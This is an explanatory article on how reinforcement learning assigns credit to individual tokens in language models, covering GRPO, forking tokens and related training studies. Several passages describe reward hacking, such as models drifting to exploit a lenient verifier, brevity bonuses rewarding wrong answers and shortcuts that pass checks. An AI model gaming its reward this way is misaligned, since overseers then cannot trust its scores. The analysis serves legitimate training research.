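# Concentrating Training Signal on Decisive Tokens: Effects on Generalization and Reward Hacking

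## How does one score for an answer become an update to every token?

Large language models write text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Reinforcement learning improves a model by sampling many answers from it, scoring them, and adjusting its parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score usually belongs to the whole answer, but the adjustment acts on individual tokens. Credit assignment is the problem of deciding how strongly to reinforce or discourage each token when only the final result has a score. In the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Zhang (2026) counts 56 credit assignment methods for language models published between January 2024 and July 2026. Many of them direct more of the update to the few tokens that determine the result.

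### One grade for thousands of choices

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) describes generation in the usual way, as a sequence of decisions. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, based on the question and everything written so far. It then samples one token from these probabilities and adds it to the text. Generation ends at a special end token or when the length budget runs out. Researchers call the model in this role the policy. A response is one complete sampled answer, including any written reasoning.

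In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program called a verifier checks the response. For mathematics it may compare final answers, and for code it may run tests. It then returns an outcome reward, usually 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise. Small details of the check can affect what the model learns. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained small models with a verifier that looked for an answer in a marked box but used the last number in the text when it found no box. The models gradually stopped boxing their answers. A stricter verifier removed the drift without lowering accuracy.

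According to Zhang, a typical response is about 500 tokens long for grade-school problems and can reach 30,000 or more for hard competition mathematics. All the tokens in a response share a single right-or-wrong score.

### The policy gradient

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. That is how one score reaches every token. To make a response more likely, training moves the parameters along the gradient of its log-probability, and this gradient splits into one piece for each position. The update multiplies each piece by a number:

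update = Σₜ cₜ · ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the token at position t, and π is the probability the model gives that token in that context. The number cₜ is the token's credit, as Singh and colleagues use the term. Positive credit shifts probability to the token from its alternatives, and negative credit does the reverse.

The oldest method, REINFORCE, sets every cₜ to the reward of the whole response. Averaged over many samples, the resulting update points along the gradient of the model's success rate, which training is meant to raise. But any single sample gives a poor estimate of that gradient. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) attributes the high variance to each token receiving the same signal regardless of its contribution. The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward, from the actual reward. The difference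 is called the advantage, and it measures how much better or worse the response did than expected.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, gets its baseline from sampling. It draws a group of G responses to the same prompt and gives response i the advantage

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If 2 responses in a group of 8 are correct, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct response gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Every token in a response then receives that response's number as its credit. In a correct response of 400 tokens, all 400 get +1.73, including the punctuation.

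*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the whole group update is the difference between two averages, the log-probability gradient of the correct responses minus that of the wrong ones, multiplied by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When a group's responses are all right or all wrong, the standard deviation is zero and the group produces no update. On Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates, the paper puts the share of such groups at 44% for groups of eight. DAPO, a GRPO variant that many later studies use for comparison, discards them.

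One problem with equal credit is that the good steps in a failed solution get the same penalty as the bad ones. Singh and colleagues give the example of a solution that sets up the problem correctly but makes a mistake in the last step.

### What a single token is worth

Two quantities make the awkwardness precise. Let s be a partial response, meaning the prompt and the tokens so far. Its success probability V(s) is the chance that the model, continuing from there, ends with a rewarded answer. Q(s, x) is the same chance after the model has added the token x. V is then the average of Q over the possible next tokens, weighted by how likely the model is to pick each. The token's own advantage is the difference:

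A(s, x) = Q(s, x) − V(s)

Suppose that V is 0.25 at the start of the example above, and that only two tokens in one of the correct responses change it. A substitution raises V to 0.70, and a later check raises it to 1. Those tokens have advantages of 0.45 and 0.30, and every other token has zero. The advantages sum to 0.75, which is the reward minus the starting value. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CreditFilter*, prove that the token advantages along any response sum to its reward minus V at the prompt. GRPO, before it divides by the standard deviation, would give each token the full 0.75.

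A token whose choice moves V sharply is a decisive token. Zhao and colleagues measure how much the choice at a position matters by the variance of Q over the possible next tokens, which they call the forking value. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (Manvi, Hong et al., 2026) trains a model to estimate V at each token of mathematical solutions. In one wrong solution to a counting problem, the estimate drops where the text adopts the formula 12!/2¹¹, well before the final answer. In a correct solution to a problem about packing squares, the text first gives 1, then retracts it and gives 1/2, and the estimate rises at the retraction. GRPO gives the mistaken 1 and its correction the same credit.

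### Estimating credit and reweighting it

One might conclude that GRPO trains models on the wrong thing. On average it does not, and the reason takes only two steps.

At any position, the next-token probabilities sum to 1, so their gradients sum to 0, and the average of ∇ log π over the model's own choices is also 0. Subtracting a baseline from the credit therefore leaves the expected update unchanged, as long as the baseline does not depend on which token the model picks. Q is by definition the average final reward given a partial response and a next token, so using Q as the credit gives the same expected update as using the final reward. Subtracting V as the baseline then makes the credit Q − V, which is the token's advantage.

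*Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general result. Even if each token has a true reward that nobody can measure, a score for the whole response is an unbiased substitute for those rewards, provided they add up to that score.

Token-level estimates make updates less noisy. In the example, suppose the first word is inconsequential and V is 0.25. If credit is reward minus baseline, the word gets +0.75 a quarter of the time and −0.25 the rest of the time. These cancel over many samples, but each update still pushes the word up or down even though it doesn't affect the outcome. An accurate token advantage would be zero every time. He and colleagues expect a baseline that changes with position to give smoother gradients, since a promising partial response has a much higher expected reward than one that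 is bound to fail.

Masking or rescaling tokens is a different operation. It keeps the shared advantage and multiplies it by a weight for each token, perhaps zero for most of them. A toy problem with two choices shows the effect. At the first choice the model picks method A or method B with equal probability; A succeeds 70% of the time and B 30%. At the second it carries out a step correctly with probability 0.95, and a slip costs 30 percentage points of success under either method. For a two-way choice, the expected push towards the better option is the product of the two probabilities and the difference in success:

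- method: 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.10
- careful step: 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.3 ≈ 0.014

Raw outcome rewards and exact token advantages both give these values on average. A mask that keeps only the position where the model is most uncertain gives 0.10 and 0, and more sampling does not recover the missing 0.014. Softer weights would keep both pushes but change their ratio. Because all positions share the same parameters, that ratio determines which position prevails when their gradients conflict. Weights that depend on the sampled token, or on how the response ended, also prevent the baseline from canceling.

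In *ARCA*, Lafuente-Mercado (2026) accepts that such weights bias the update, meaning that they change its average relative to equal credit, but argues that the lower variance may be worth it. He also points out that learned value estimates are biased in practice. This is fair, but the effect of that bias depends on how training uses the estimate. An inaccurate V leaves the average update unchanged when it serves only as a baseline and does not depend on the sampled token. When the change in estimated V from one token to the next becomes the credit itself, as in the most sample-efficient setting of Manvi and colleagues, errors in V enter the update directly. A better estimator reduces those errors, whereas a mask changes the target of training even if the measurements are perfect. It is an open question whether the changed target is worse, because the expected gradient concerns reward on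 the training problems, and an update that departs from it could conceivably produce a model that does better elsewhere.

### The complication of normalization

GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the relative weight of prompts, because GRPO computes a separate divisor for each one. He et al. treat the division as a harmless rescaling of the learning rate, which would be right if the divisor were the same for all prompts. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) shows that without the division, the expected update is (G − 1)/G times the gradient of the success rate, or 7/8 of the gradient for a group of G = 8 responses. Bay and Yearick show that with the division, large groups push up 2·arcsin(√p) instead of the success rate p. The slope of that function is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 for a prompt the model solves half the time and about 4.6 for one it solves 5% of the time. Hard and easy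 prompts therefore gain weight relative to those of medium difficulty.

Dividing by the standard deviation of a prompt's scores affects the balance between prompts but does not single out tokens. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that GRPO's objective remains an increasing function of each prompt's success probability, so the expected update for one prompt changes in size but keeps its direction. The original GRPO also divides by response length, which, according to *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gives short correct responses larger updates and penalizes long wrong ones less. The paper's variant, Dr. GRPO, drops both divisions and produced substantially shorter wrong responses.

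Papers disagree on whether GRPO should divide by the standard deviation. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends the division as a way to adapt the step size to each prompt. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) found that it made models overconfident when predicting chance outcomes, while models trained with GRPO without it stayed calibrated. The reward was the same in both cases, so changing how the update weighted it was enough to alter the models' behaviour.

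### When the reward and the goal come apart

V and Q measure the chance of reward, and the reward may be flawed. If a wrong answer can pass the verifier, the tokens that lead to it also have high advantages, so training will reinforce them even if credit is estimated perfectly.

Reward hacking means raising the training reward in ways that do not serve the intended goal, or that harm it. *EFRame* (2025) describes a simple way this can happen in GRPO. If a small bonus for brevity is added to the reward for correctness and every answer in a group is wrong, the rewards differ only by the bonus, so the shortest wrong answers get positive advantages. Dividing by the standard deviation then scales these advantages up to the usual size, even when the bonus is tiny.

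A shortcut is a feature or strategy that earns reward in training but fails once the cue or loophole it relies on is gone. If the correct option in a set of multiple-choice questions is always the longest, a model can score well by picking the longest option, but it will do badly on questions where length doesn't predict the answer.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, without a separate reward model. *DeepSeekMath* shows that its update also multiplies each token's log-probability gradient by a coefficient, so the question of which tokens should count for more applies to DPO too.

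Concentrating the update on decisive tokens could plausibly have any of three effects. It could teach shortcuts faster, since the token that opens a loophole is as decisive as the token that begins a sound proof. It could narrow the model's behaviour, because decisive positions are where the model still has real alternatives, and strong updates there may remove them. Or it could make the model more robust, by reducing the random updates that equal credit gives to incidental wording. These effects can occur together. For instance, a model may become more accurate on familiar problems and less varied in how it solves them.

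## How much of the outcome turns on single tokens?

All of these effects assume that an answer can depend on a few tokens. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) calls this the Forking Tokens Hypothesis and proposes that replacing one token with another the model could easily have chosen may change the outcome of the text that follows. Suppose someone asks a model who the British head of state is, and the model begins by stating the current year. If it writes 2021, it will probably name Queen Elizabeth, and if it writes 2024, King Charles. In either case, the model is almost certain by the time it reaches the name, so its confidence in the final answer does not show that the answer depended on the year.

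### Resampling from every token

To look for such tokens, Bigelow and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write one answer. At each position in that answer, they took every alternative token above a probability cutoff, added it to the preceding text, and had the model finish the answer many times. A second language model extracted the final answers. The counts, weighted by the model's probabilities, give an outcome distribution for each position, such as 70% for one answer and 30% for another. A fork is a sudden change in this distribution, and they used a statistical test to find these changes.

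In one question from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely until token 34, where probability shifted almost entirely to Mia Sara, a wrong answer. Many such forks appeared across seven tasks, some at content words such as a year and others at a choice between "that" and "who", at punctuation marks or at spaces.

The method takes a lot of compute, and using fewer samples to reduce it can mislead. If half of all continuations lead to one answer, 20 continuations estimate that share with a standard error of 11 percentage points, which can look like a fork. With 1,000 continuations, the error is 1.6 points. Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, used the larger sample size on two questions and found that most of the fluctuation disappeared. The distribution stayed flat or drifted slowly over long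 stretches, with sharp breaks at a few points. On 100 multiple-choice questions, the differences between repeated estimates shrank with sample size just as pure sampling noise would. The 2024 paper had described GPT-3.5's uncertainty as considerably more chaotic than its confident answers suggest, but some of that chaos may have been sampling noise.

The remaining forks are so narrow that Bigelow and colleagues missed them almost entirely when they resampled only every 16th token. But they studied two models with eight billion parameters, and resampled only one of them at every token, on continuations of at most 400 tokens. The results might differ for long competition solutions.

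An outcome distribution also contains more information than reward does. A token that moves the model from one wrong answer to another changes the distribution, so it counts as a fork, but it doesn't change the chance of success.

### A fixed total of variance

The forking value, the variance of Q introduced above, counts only changes in the chance of success:

ν(s) = Σₓ π(x | s) · (Q(s, x) − V(s))²

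This is the average squared token advantage at that position. Zhao and colleagues prove that the forking values along a response have a fixed expected total. With V as the success probability at the prompt,

Σₜ E[ν(sₜ)] = V(1 − V)

The right-hand side is the variance of a reward that equals 1 with probability V and 0 otherwise. The proof uses the earlier result that the token advantages sum to the reward minus V. Each advantage averages zero over the possible next tokens, whatever came before it, so advantages at different positions are uncorrelated. The variance of their sum is therefore the sum of their variances, and each of those variances is the expected forking value at that position.

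A prompt with V = 0.5 has a reward variance of 0.25. Suppose one token is a fork that leads with equal chance to a success probability of 0.9 or 0.1. Each branch is 0.4 away from the average, so the fork contributes 0.4² = 0.16 to the variance, or 64% of the total. Later tokens account for the remaining 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

The identity allows the total to be spread over many tokens. A thousand tokens with a forking value of 0.00025 each would add up to 0.25, and each would typically move the chance of success by only 1.6 percentage points. The identity also limits the total for a given prompt, which is 0.0475 if the model succeeds 5% of the time and zero if it always or never succeeds. The total is an average over responses to the prompt, so one response may contain a large fork and another none.

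### Fork probability and fork consequence

Measuring a forking value takes many continuations, because each possible next token has its own Q. Zhao and colleagues split the value into two factors, ν = C · κ, and only one of them takes much computation to measure.

The fork probability C is the chance that two independent draws of the next token differ, which is 1 − Σₓ π(x | s)². The model already computes these probabilities when it generates a token, so C takes almost no extra computation. The fork consequence κ is half the average squared difference in success probability between two draws that differ, and estimating it requires sampled continuations. In the example above, two draws differ half the time, and their success probabilities are then 0.8 apart, so C = 0.5, κ = 0.8²/2 = 0.32, and their product is 0.16.

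Zhao and colleagues measured both factors on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model from Alibaba with eight billion parameters, before any reinforcement learning. They took 400 correct and 400 wrong responses to mathematics problems that the model sometimes solves, and ranked the tokens of each response by entropy, the usual measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token. From each of 16 rank bands they drew positions at random. At each position they branched on the most probable tokens and on two random draws from the rest, and continued every branch 48 times. The whole measurement took 3.58 million continuations. For correct responses, some of the bands came out as follows:

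| Entropy rank within the response | Fork probability | Fork consequence (× 1,000) | Forking value (× 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| top 0.25% | 0.87 | 9.5 | 8.2 |
| 0.5–1% | 0.80 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 5–7.5% | 0.56 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| 15–20% | 0.28 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| 40–60% | 0.03 | 2.4 | 0.1 |

The fork probability falls roughly exponentially with rank, halving about every 9 percentage points in correct responses and every 14 in wrong ones. The consequence is roughly flat until the very top. In the top 0.25%, about two tokens per response, it is six times its average over ranks 2.5–20%. Wrong responses have a proportionally similar peak at a lower level. Beyond the top 20%, the model picks an alternative so rarely that the estimates of consequence are too noisy to show a trend. CreditFilter, the training method Zhao and colleagues based on these measurements, follows the fork probability and treats the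 consequence as constant.

The most uncertain fifth of tokens holds 62% of the forking value in correct responses and 82% in wrong ones. The band averages imply that the most uncertain 0.25% holds only about 6.5% in correct responses, though that is 26 times its share of the tokens. Much of the 38% outside the top fifth comes from the 30–40% band, where the confidence interval for the forking value runs from 0.1 to 1.6 thousandths, so the true share outside the top fifth could be a good deal smaller or larger.

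These averages show how well uncertainty locates the forks, but not how concentrated the forks are within one response. A forking value of 0.0082 corresponds to a shift of about 9 percentage points in the chance of success. The average could come from a shift of that size at every top-ranked position, or from large forks at a few of them and none at the rest. The flat curves with sharp breaks in *Forking Fast* make the second explanation more plausible, although they come from different models and questions.

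An earlier measurement by Zhao and colleagues, which used less compute, with four branches and eight continuations per branch, put the top fifth's share at 68% and 63%. Its forking values added up to between 2.4 and 3.0 times the reward variance, so its profile across ranks is more reliable than its totals. The same method on seven other models showed the fork probability declining similarly, though much more slowly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Those samples were too small to determine how the forking value itself declines.

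### Why uncertainty does not make a token decisive

The forking value is small wherever the model is confident. The consequence never exceeds one half, so the forking value is at most C/2, which is about 0.01 when one token has a probability of 99%.

High uncertainty at a token does not guarantee that the token affects the outcome. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which a model picks two tokens, each by a fair coin flip, and the reward depends only on the second. Both positions have the same entropy and a fork probability of 0.5, but the first has a forking value of 0 and the second has a forking value of 0.25.

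Ordinary prose has many choices like the first one. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a model undecided between "company" and "company's". An entropy threshold marks the position as a fork, whereas comparing continuations tests whether the choice affects the result. Even in the top band of the table, the average consequence is about 2% of its maximum, so most of the model's uncertain choices on these problems seem to have little effect on the outcome.

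A position can also have a low forking value even when the token sampled there decides the outcome. Suppose the model has a 1% chance of sampling a wrong token at some position, and the solution fails if it does and succeeds otherwise. The position's forking value is about 0.01 because the error is rare, but the wrong token has an advantage of −0.99 when it is sampled. A weight based only on uncertainty would give that token little weight, even though it is the sole cause of the failure.

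### How few token distributions change in training

A token can matter to the answer even if training didn't change the model's choice there. In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied how RLVR changes these choices. They compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two models trained from it, one with DAPO and the other, SimpleRL, with GRPO. For each pair, they ran both models over the trained model's answers to the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American math competition, and compared the next-token probabilities at every position.

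They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the mean KL divergence of the two distributions from their average. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and log 2, about 0.69, when they have no token in common. More than 83% of positions had a divergence near zero under DAPO, and more than 98% did under SimpleRL. DAPO may have changed more positions because it has looser limits on each update and no penalty for moving away from the base model.

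Meng and colleagues inflated the agreement between the models by cutting each distribution down to its most probable tokens, up to a total of 70%, before computing the divergence, as they did when sampling. If both models give the same token more than 70%, the divergence is exactly zero, even when one gives it 75% and the other 99%. But the pattern held when they repeated the analysis on estimates of the full distributions.

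The changes are largest on average near the start of a response and rise slightly again near the end. The word at a position is a poor predictor of how much that position changed. For example, "the" is among the most frequent words at positions that changed a lot, but the two models agree at most of its occurrences. The base model was already confident at most of the positions that stayed the same. But DAPO also changed some positions where the base model was confident, so selecting tokens by the base model's uncertainty would miss some of its changes.

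Even where the distributions differ, training mostly reorders the base model's existing candidate tokens. The trained model's first choice was among the base model's top three at over 80% of the changed positions under DAPO and over 90% under SimpleRL. Under DAPO, only about 5% of the first choices at changed positions had a probability below 1% in the base model.

For comparison, Meng and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model to imitate 42,000 examples from a dataset of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. This changed many more positions, and more strongly. They conclude that sparse change is not a general feature of fine-tuning. That seems right, but the comparison doesn't isolate the training method, since imitating another model's text could require changes at more positions than reinforcing the base model's own text.

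### Swapping tokens between the base and trained models

To test whether the changed positions account for the gain in accuracy, Meng and colleagues let the two models write answers together. In the forward experiment, the base model writes, but wherever the models' divergence exceeds a small threshold, the trained model supplies the next token and the base model continues from there. In the reverse experiment, the models swap roles.

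The table gives the average number of tokens per response that the swaps changed, not counting swaps where the replacement was the same token.

| Test | Trained model | Main writer | Tokens changed | Share of response | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | base | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | over 25% |
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | trained | 29 | 5.0% | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
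| AIME 2024 | DAPO | base | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | over 44% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | trained | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | base | 13 | 1.5% | 5.3% | over 14% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | trained | 31 | 4.7% | 12.7% | under 4% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | base | 230 | 6.5% | about 5% | over 33% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | trained | 181 | 9.9% | 32% | under 4.5% |

Thirteen tokens from SimpleRL raised the base model's score on AIME 2025 slightly above SimpleRL's. Meng and colleagues suggest that mixing tokens from the two models may avoid some of the trained model's failures.

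The swaps recover the gain partly by construction, because a model that uses the trained model's token wherever the two noticeably disagree is effectively close to the trained model. The more informative result is how few tokens need swapping, though this depends on the method. DAPO, which produced the larger gains, requires hundreds of swaps per response.

Meng and colleagues also capped the number of swaps and let the main writer finish alone after the last one. Accuracy changed gradually as they raised the cap, and the first few swaps already had a measurable effect. The gain seems to come from many small decisions, but the experiment doesn't show how much any one of them contributes.

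Most of the substituted tokens looked reasonable in context, and many were interchangeable to a human reader. This seems to conflict with the "company" example, where the near-synonyms are supposed to be harmless. Both can be true, since a model may continue differently after two phrasings that mean the same to a person. We can therefore tell whether a choice is harmless only by comparing the continuations.

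### From decisive tokens to a training rule

Few tokens decide an answer, and few tokens change in training, but the claim that training should use only those few needs its own evidence.

The models in *Sparse but Critical* were trained with GRPO and DAPO, which gave tokens equal credit, yet the resulting changes were sparse. Sparse change therefore doesn't show that the updates on other tokens were wasted. Because positions share parameters, updates on the tokens that ended up unchanged may have helped keep them that way while training altered the rest. The final set of changed positions is also hard to know in advance. When Meng and colleagues tracked a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, through DAPO training, the overlap between the positions changed so far and the final set rose sharply only near the end.

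A model can still learn from positions with a small forking value. By the more thorough measurement, the 80% of tokens where Qwen3-8B-Base is least uncertain hold between 18% and 38% of the forking value. A mask that keeps only the top 20% discards what the model could learn from the rest, just as the mask in the toy problem discarded the careful step.

Meng and colleagues ran a small direct test on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. One version gave extra weight to the tokens whose probabilities had changed most in recent updates, and another to those that had changed least. The weights changed a token's credit by at most 15%. Over three runs each, average accuracy on three competition sets was 42.5% for plain DAPO, 45.1% when favouring the most-changed tokens and 44.9% when favouring the least-changed. The two weightings helped about equally, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the benefit comes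 from concentrating on the tokens that change.

The results of training on only the most uncertain tokens depend on how those tokens are selected. In single runs by Zhao and colleagues, training on the most uncertain 20% did worse than DAPO when they selected tokens across a whole batch, but better than DAPO on the two harder of three tests when they selected tokens within each response.

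## What does equal credit already do token by token?

GRPO gives every token in a response the same credit, but the tokens' probabilities do not all move in the same direction. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, measured the log-probability of each sampled token before and after a single update. Nearly half of the tokens moved against the sign of their response's advantage. The proportions of tokens that became more or less likely were almost the same in correct and wrong responses, and the changes were similar in size. Most of these reversals disappeared when the update used only correct responses, so they seem to come from interactions between correct and wrong responses.

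### How one token's update moves another

All tokens share the model's parameters, so a step taken for one token also changes the probabilities of others. Let gⱼ be the gradient of token j's log-probability, Aₖ the credit of token k, N the number of tokens in the batch and η the step size. To first order, one update changes the log-probability of token j by

Δ log pⱼ ≈ (η/N) · ( Aⱼ‖gⱼ‖² + Σₖ≠ⱼ Aₖ⟨gⱼ, gₖ⟩ )

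The first term is the effect of the token's own credit. The second adds up the effects of the other tokens, each multiplied by its coupling ⟨gⱼ, gₖ⟩, which is large when the two gradients point the same way. If the second term is large enough and has the opposite sign to the first, the token moves against its own credit.

Computing these couplings for a whole model takes a lot of compute, so Cheng and colleagues approximate them using only the last layer, which turns the model's hidden state h into next-token probabilities. For that layer, the coupling is the product ⟨hⱼ, hₖ⟩ · ⟨rⱼ, rₖ⟩. The vector r has one entry per vocabulary token, which is 1 if that token was sampled and 0 otherwise, minus the probability the model gave it.

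Cheng and colleagues give the second factor as (1 − pⱼ)(1 − pₖ) for two occurrences of the same token with probabilities pⱼ and pₖ. The factor is 0.49 for two occurrences of "so" that the model predicted with probability 0.3, and 0.0001 for two that it predicted with probability 0.99. The exact value also includes the overlap between the two distributions on other tokens, which can at most double it. For two different tokens, the factor is usually near zero because the model rarely gives either one much probability at the place where it sampled the other. Strong coupling therefore occurs mainly between identical tokens predicted with low confidence.

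A real fork is an exception. If the model is evenly split between "add" and "multiply" and samples "add" in a correct response and "multiply" in a failed one, the factor is −0.5, so penalizing "multiply" makes "add" more likely in the correct response.

Cheng and colleagues tested the prediction by removing chosen tokens from an update and checking whether another token became less likely. This happened about 50% of the time when they removed random tokens and about 75% of the time when they removed identical, low-confidence tokens. Removing tokens that met only one of the two conditions gave about 66% or 43%, depending on the condition. They used plain gradient descent because the first step of Adam, the usual optimizer, nearly ignores the size of each gradient. The test confirms which tokens are coupled, but the strength of the coupling may differ in ordinary training.

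### What survives when a group's gradients add up

The cancellation hypothesis follows from this coupling. Tokens that correct and wrong responses have in common receive opposing pushes, which cancel, while tokens more specific to the correct responses keep their reinforcement. Take any feature of the responses, such as a phrase, and let mᵢ measure how strongly the gradient of response i favours it. The group's total push on the feature is

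S = Σᵢ Aᵢ mᵢ = Σᵢ Aᵢ (mᵢ − m̄)

where m̄ is the group's average. The two forms are equal because the advantages in a group sum to zero, and the second is the covariance between the feature and the advantage, multiplied by the size of the group. In the earlier group of eight, two correct responses have credits of +1.73 and six wrong ones have −0.58. If m is simply 1 for responses that contain a phrase and 0 for the rest, a phrase in all eight gets a total of zero, and a phrase found only in the two correct ones gets 3.46.

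This filter keeps whatever correlates with reward, whether or not it causes success. If both correct responses and one wrong one happen to open with "Okay", the opening gets a net credit of about 2.9, even if it had no effect on the answer. Such coincidences average out over fresh samples. But if a token helps a wrong answer pass the verifier, more sampling makes its reinforcement more reliable.

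Cheng and colleagues tested what the filter keeps in practice by comparing two updates on the same batch, each from the same starting model. An update on correct responses alone mostly raised the probability of template and formatting tokens. The full GRPO update shifted the increase towards nouns, verbs and the conjunctions that connect steps of reasoning.

They also estimated the value of individual tokens by sampling 256 continuations with the token in place and 256 from just before it. Tokens that GRPO had made more likely were more valuable on average than tokens it had made less likely, in both correct and incorrect responses. The gap was largest among the most uncertain 40% of tokens, and it grew with batch size and the number of responses per prompt. At this sample size, an estimate for a single token can be off by several percentage points, so only the averages are informative.

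Cheng and colleagues call this hidden credit assignment, but it may mostly be the effect of a baseline, viewed token by token. With right-or-wrong rewards, training only on correct responses amounts to REINFORCE without a baseline, and its average gradient for a given prompt points in the same direction as GRPO's. Wrong responses would then leave the average direction unchanged, but they remove much of the noise that a finite batch of correct responses adds to the updates on formatting and other shared text.

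Common training software can weaken the cancellation. It often splits a batch at random into smaller ones for successive updates, so the correct and wrong responses to one prompt may end up in different updates. Cheng and colleagues kept all responses to a prompt together and delayed each update until both correct and wrong responses were well represented. The table gives average accuracy in percent on six mathematics benchmarks.

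| Model | GRPO | Prompts kept together | Balanced rewards | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8 | 42.3 | 42.4 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 31.9 | 33.7 | 35.5 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 49.1 | 50.2 | 50.1 | 50.8 |

The largest gain is on the model whose ordinary GRPO run collapsed during training, so a large part of that gain is in stability. Balancing also discards some responses and changes the mix of prompts, which could help for reasons other than cancellation. The reverse experiment is more direct evidence, because putting correct and wrong responses into separate updates made training substantially worse.

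### Unlikely tokens have the largest gradients

Even with equal credit, tokens' gradients differ greatly in size. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) proves that the size of a token's gradient, measured at any layer's activations, lies between two bounds proportional to 1 − π, where π is the token's probability. With equal credit, the bounds for a token of probability 0.1 are 90 times those for a token of probability 0.99.

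They then updated a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Using only tokens with a probability below 0.25 produced nearly the same pattern of changes as using all tokens. High-probability tokens changed more when the update excluded them than when it used only them.

In responses with positive advantage, slightly fewer than half of the tokens with probability above 0.75 became more likely. Yang and colleagues count the rest as errors, but in the cancellation account a reversal can be useful. The sign of the response's advantage is a poor standard for judging a token's update, because a token can lower the chance of success and still appear in a correct answer. A token with probability 0.99 also has an advantage of at most 0.01 in magnitude, so there is often little reason for its probability to change. Still,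 performance fell clearly when Yang and colleagues left high-probability tokens out of training, so those tokens do contribute something.

The first remedy, Advantage Reweighting, multiplies each token's credit by απ + (1 − α), where π is the token's probability. With α = 0.3, a token of probability 0.1 keeps 73% of its credit. The second, Lopti, updates tokens with a probability below 0.5 first and the rest afterwards, so that the second step can correct side effects of the first. On the puzzles, Advantage Reweighting improved a three-billion-parameter model's performance over GRPO by 35.9%, Lopti by 38.5%, and the two together by 46.2%. On mathematics, the gains were only 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points, from runs with a single random seed. Values of α outside 0.2–0.3 could do worse than GRPO on the puzzles, and reversing the order of Lopti's two steps made training collapse.

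Which tokens dominate training also depends on how many updates it takes on each batch of samples. GRPO compares a token's current probability with its probability when the model sampled it, and clipping drops the token's gradient once the ratio has moved too far in the direction of its credit. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) shows that this ratio varies more for unlikely tokens, so clipping removes more of them as the updates add up. Taking more updates per batch therefore shifts dominance from unlikely tokens to likely ones.

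The same paper tested Yang and colleagues' remedy on mathematics with Qwen2.5-7B. With 16 updates per batch, the remedy scored 26.5% and DAPO scored 36.0%, which fits the explanation. With two updates per batch, the remedy should have helped if the explanation is right, but it scored 33.4% and DAPO scored 38.7%. The paper's own method sets a separate clipping range for each band of token probability, with wider ranges where the ratios vary more. It scored 39.9% with two updates per batch and 38.7% with 16.

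*Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) reports that in tasks where a model reasons before each action, reasoning tokens dominate the update under equal credit, even though a few action decisions mostly determine the outcome. On two puzzle games and a simulated web shop, models trained with equal credit often reached a good policy and then lost it. The paper's token weighting method, ActFocus, prevented the drop or helped the model recover.

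### Nonsense inside correct answers

A response can contain errors and still reach the right answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes a rewarded geometry solution that breaks into corrupted formulas and a stretch of Korean containing the word "Daisy", then restates the problem and solves it. GRPO reinforces the nonsense as strongly as the solution. Lou and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 mark local errors in the positively rewarded responses of a small Qwen model during its first 50 updates. At each checkpoint they examined, the marked passages contained between 1,942 and 3,119 tokens, so the errors were not disappearing by themselves.

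If such a token lowers the chance of success, its average credit is negative. But a token the model samples once in a thousand times may appear in a correct response and get a large push upwards long before it appears in enough failures to offset that push.

Lou and colleagues' remedy, TACO, looks for tokens that are unlikely even by the standards of their context. Its risk score is

risk = log α − log p − H

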